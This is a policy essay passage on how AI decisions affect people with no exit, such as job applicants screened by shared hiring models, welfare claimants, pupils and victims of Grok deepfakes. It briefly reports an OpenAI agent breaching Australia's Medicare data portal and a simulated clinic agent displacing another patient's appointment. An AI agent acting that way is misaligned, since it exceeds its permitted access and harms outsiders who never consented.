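Applying elsewhere works best when the next employer judges an applicant afresh. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one vendor, pymetrics, to test what happens when the next employer does not. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people made 4.2 million applications through pymetrics to 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a model trained on how the employer's current staff played the games then decided whether to recommend the applicant. The models turned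 down about 42% of applications, and those applicants were unlikely to get any further.

Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, so an applicant who played badly had the same results when applying to the next employer that used Pymetrics. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the others.

The models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions for all four, and 4% of people who applied to ten for all ten. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, those rates would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but the observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' own, more careful baseline. Researchers call this pattern, in which the same people get the same result everywhere, outcome homogenization.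 Rejections looked independent, however, in an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which were not known to all use the same vendor.

Applicants could still get around a rejection by applying widely. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people who applied only to plausible jobs would need 25 applications to cut their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

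Employers might reduce this problem by buying from different companies, but perhaps only slightly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. When each employer used a model picked at random from the 20, around 20% of applicants still got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, so better models may not make employers' decisions more varied.

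Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that what matters is whether people get jobs, not whether they pass a screening stage. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one however employers choose, so a shared ranking may change who misses out but not how many people do. The runner-up isn't shut out either, because the next employer takes the best of the remaining candidates. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

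This is a good answer to the fear that shared algorithms will leave more people unemployed, but it doesn't restore the exit. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer had one job to fill. When employers ranked people at random, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as one who sent a single application. When all the employers used the same model, the difference fell to about twice as likely, which is arguably fairer to people who don't have time to send 30. A shared algorithm therefore makes persistence, the one thing a rejected applicant can control, less useful. It also makes voice more useful, because correcting the algorithm would help applicants at every employer that uses it.

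### Benefits, policing and insurance

Public services often have only one provider, which leaves people no alternative. In the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, the government sent hundreds of thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits, mostly between 2016 and 2019. Its software estimated their fortnightly income by averaging their annual tax records, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. The calculation was much simpler than AI, but like anyone whom a government judges by software, the people who received the demands couldn't adjust the calculation or claim benefits from a different government.

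People can't choose their police force. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. He sued, and under a 2024 settlement the city's police may no longer arrest people based only on a facial recognition match. That rule protects everyone in Detroit, including people who don't know the police use such software.

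Insurance customers have more choice while they are healthy, because they can switch to another insurer if they dislike how theirs uses AI. But once an insurer has refused to pay for an operation, the patient usually can't switch in time.

### Pupils, employees and teenagers

Some pupils use AI in class, but their school and its suppliers control the settings. Kelly Clancy, a mother in Brooklyn, learned from her son that his school was replacing physical books with AI-powered reading assessments. In 2025 she joined other parents to demand a moratorium on AI in New York City's classrooms, according to Keierleber in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*.

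These parents wanted a rule for every pupil, not permission to withdraw their own children. An individual opt-out might not have achieved much, because a child excused from an AI reading assessment would still sit in a class the teacher had planned around it. Somebody would also have to prepare an alternative, and parents may not want their child to be the only one doing something different.

The campaign worked, at least for a year. In September 2026, New York blocked AI for roughly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade and limited high school students to specific uses. Within hours, Los Angeles followed with a moratorium on AI on school devices for the 2026–27 school year (Walker, 2026, *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*). The district is reviewing its AI policies in the meantime (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). In November, Seattle parents and students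 gathered outside their district's headquarters to demand a pause too (KIRO 7, 2026, *Parents call on Seattle Public Schools to pause AI use in classrooms*).

Districts then discovered that they couldn't easily opt out either. Switching generative AI off for a whole district is very difficult and perhaps impossible, according to Klein (2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*), and Walker notes that Google's Gemini can appear when pupils run a search on a school Chromebook. In November, Google announced that schools would lose access to its search engine unless they opted in to AI (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (LA School Report, 2026) gives January as the starting date. A district could therefore refuse the AI features only by giving up a search engine that its pupils use every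 day.

The Los Angeles school district, which has half a million students, blocked the AI features in Google's search results despite the company's threat to cut schools' search access. The district made no formal announcement, and the change surprised parents, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, PBS News, 2026). The same article reports that some districts are considering dropping Google's products entirely unless the company gives them a permanent way to avoid the AI. In early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate Google.

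A large school district can threaten to drop Google, the kind of threat Hirschman thought would strengthen voice. Losing one family's Chromebook would barely affect Google, but losing Los Angeles would hurt its business. Parents gained that leverage by persuading an elected public body to act for all of them. However, the threat is only partly credible because replacing Google across a district would be slow and expensive. The dispute was still unresolved in early December.

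It is unclear whether parents organized because they had no settings to change. The timing fits, but there is no comparison group of districts that offered individual opt-outs, and concern was already widespread. A growing majority of American voters worry about AI's effect on learning, according to a poll described by Gardenswartz (2026) in *Poll*.

A pupil who relied on AI to follow lessons can't opt out of a district-wide ban, just as Clancy's son couldn't opt out of the reading assessment. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that AI has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English. An exception for pupils who rely on it would help them without reopening the question of the ban for everyone.

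Some companies have offered contracts as a compromise. Microsoft agreed in September to privacy and safety terms written by the American Federation of Teachers, a union, and Anthropic has since adopted them. The terms forbid using pupils' data to train AI models, ban chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, and let schools seek damages for violations. But they bind Microsoft only in districts that add them to their contracts, and about two dozen districts had shown interest by December. Clancy called the terms "a giant nothingburger" because they don't address AI's effects on learning and well-being.

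Employees are in a similar position to pupils. An employer can choose an assistant, turn on its monitoring features and let staff change only its color scheme. Staff can quit, but few people would give up a salary over a chatbot. The European Union's AI Act therefore bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons.

Teenagers have more control over AI systems at home than at school, but they share it with their parents. ChatGPT's parental controls let parents link their account to their teenager's and switch off features such as memory. These controls apply only to the linked teenager's account, so they don't affect what a classmate's assistant will produce about that teenager.

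### Harm to people who aren't using the system

In January 2026, women found that strangers on X were using Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to edit photographs the women had posted so that they appeared undressed. Personal settings could not protect them, because even if a woman deleted her account, other people could still give Grok a picture they had saved. As regulators in several countries threatened action, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

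That second change was a new limit, and the people who most needed it were not necessarily Grok users. The change is evidence against the expectation that a company hears mainly from users who want looser rules. But the images were on a public network, where victims, journalists and regulators could see them. When someone makes a sexualized image in a private chat and shows it to three friends, the person in it may never find out.

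The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives victims a personal remedy by requiring platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The victim must first find the image, and she may have to repeat the process on other sites. The law makes it easier to limit the damage after publication, whereas a restriction on the image generator can stop someone from making the image.

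AI agents can harm outsiders their users have never thought about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Until then, the government could not have warned anyone whose information was at risk. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Australians who had never opened ChatGPT had no setting that would have protected them, and they could not reasonably have been expected to give up public health insurance to avoid OpenAI.

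Agents can also cause problems for outsiders without breaking into anything. In a mild example from *Worse Together*, one patient's agent at a simulated clinic could get an urgent appointment only by moving someone else's.

### Leaving an assistant that knows you

Some people could leave an AI system but would lose too much by doing so. Suppose teaching a new assistant about your work, family and preferences takes five hours, and the new assistant saves you two minutes a day. You would need 150 days to get that time back, or 30 if transferring your old assistant's memory cut the five hours to one.

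Transfer tools have improved a good deal. ChatGPT users can download their chat history. Tools that Google launched in 2026 let people paste their old assistant's summary of them into Gemini or upload a file of past chats. European law also gives people the right to receive data they have provided to a company, in a form that another company's software can read. Regulators have interpreted this right as excluding conclusions a company draws from the data, so it may not cover everything an assistant has inferred about someone.

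These tools transfer facts better than behavior. Gemini can learn from a summary that a user is a nurse who works nights and hates bullet points, but it will still respond in its own way. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o wanted to keep the way it responded. People who use agents will probably also have to reconnect their apps and decide again what the new agent may do on its own.

In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) treats dependence as a general feature of AI, writing that "where the Internet enabled exit, AI deepens dependency". He wants rules that would let people move between systems and combine models. This recommendation is sound, but he overstates the contrast between the Internet and AI. Anyone who left Facebook in 2015 had to leave their friends' posts behind, which was arguably harder than moving a page of notes from ChatGPT to Gemini.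 Komaitis also makes an exception for models that people can run on their own computers. His argument is stronger for AI used by employers, police forces and welfare offices, because people can't avoid it by choosing a different product.

The table applies the four questions to these cases.

| Person affected | Is this person the user? | Can they change the behavior? | Would that remove the harm? | Is there a usable alternative? |
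|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user who dislikes emoji | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job applicant | No | No | Not applicable | Other employers, unless their software gives the same result |
| Benefit claimant or police suspect | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Insurance customer | No | No | Not applicable | Sometimes, before making a claim |
| Pupil | Yes | Rarely; the school or supplier decides | Partly | Another school |
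| Employee | Often | Rarely; the employer decides | Partly | Another job |
| Teenager at home | Yes | Partly; a parent may decide | Only for their own assistant | Often |
| Person in a sexualized deepfake | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Patient whose records an agent reaches | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| User with years of stored memory | Yes | Within the company's bounds | Sometimes | Yes, but some of the memory is lost |

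### Rights to refuse and rules for everyone

Lawmakers can create an exit where none exists. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people refuse decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

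The word "alone" leaves a gap for cases where a person makes the final decision. Workday says recruiters do, and many companies could say the same about their software. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

In the United States, the right to opt out of automated decisions varies by state and often doesn't cover the people who need it most. Colorado's privacy law lets residents opt out of some automated profiling, but its definition of a consumer excludes job applicants. From January 1, 2027, California's rules require businesses to let people opt out of technology that replaces, or nearly replaces, human judgment in important decisions, including hiring. Businesses can instead let people appeal to a human, and some hiring tools are exempt. New York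 City requires employers to tell applicants that they may request an alternative to automated screening, but not to provide one.

Figures on how often people use these rights are scarce. Health insurance offers a rough guide, although humans as well as software make the decisions. According to KFF, a health policy research organization, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the treatment requests that private Medicare plans in the United States denied in 2023. The plans wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 117 were appealed and 96 reversed, while 883 went unchallenged. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the unchallenged denials were more likely to be justified. But if only a quarter of them were wrong, about 221 patients would have missed treatment they should have had, more than twice as many as the appeals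 helped.

Other laws set one rule for everyone, so people benefit without having to do anything. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills. An applicant still has to sue, but every employer in the state has a stronger reason to check its software beforehand.

Common rules can fail too. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. A state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement of the law. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research showing that employers have wide discretion to decide whether it applies to them.

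The audits can also miss disparities at individual positions, because the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers. Across all positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators become suspicious when the ratio is below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of them fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. A bad audit rule affects every applicant, so improving it depends on people pressing for a better one.

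A right to opt out of an AI system's decisions could weaken collective pressure to change the system, just as a personalization setting could. The effect could be stronger because the people most likely to use the right are those with time, confidence and perhaps a lawyer. No study appears to have tested this for AI decisions.

Robodebt shows another way individual remedies can fail to produce a remedy for everyone. People could ask a tribunal to review their debts, and from 2017 some of them won. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions of that kind, so each win canceled one person's debt while the government kept sending demands. People kept complaining, but the review system let officials deal with the complaints one at a time. The government abandoned its method only in late 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

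A person who exercises an individual right can also change the outcome for others. The European ruling on credit scores began after a lender refused one woman in Germany, and it now applies across the EU. Mobley also started his case alone. Unlike the early Robodebt reviews, both cases were heard in public, by courts whose decisions could apply to other people.

When legislators grant a right to human review, they could also require companies and agencies to publish how many people ask for a review and how many succeed, and to recheck similar cases whenever a review uncovers a fault in the system. An insurer that lost four out of five appeals over one type of treatment would then have to recheck its denials for patients who never appealed.
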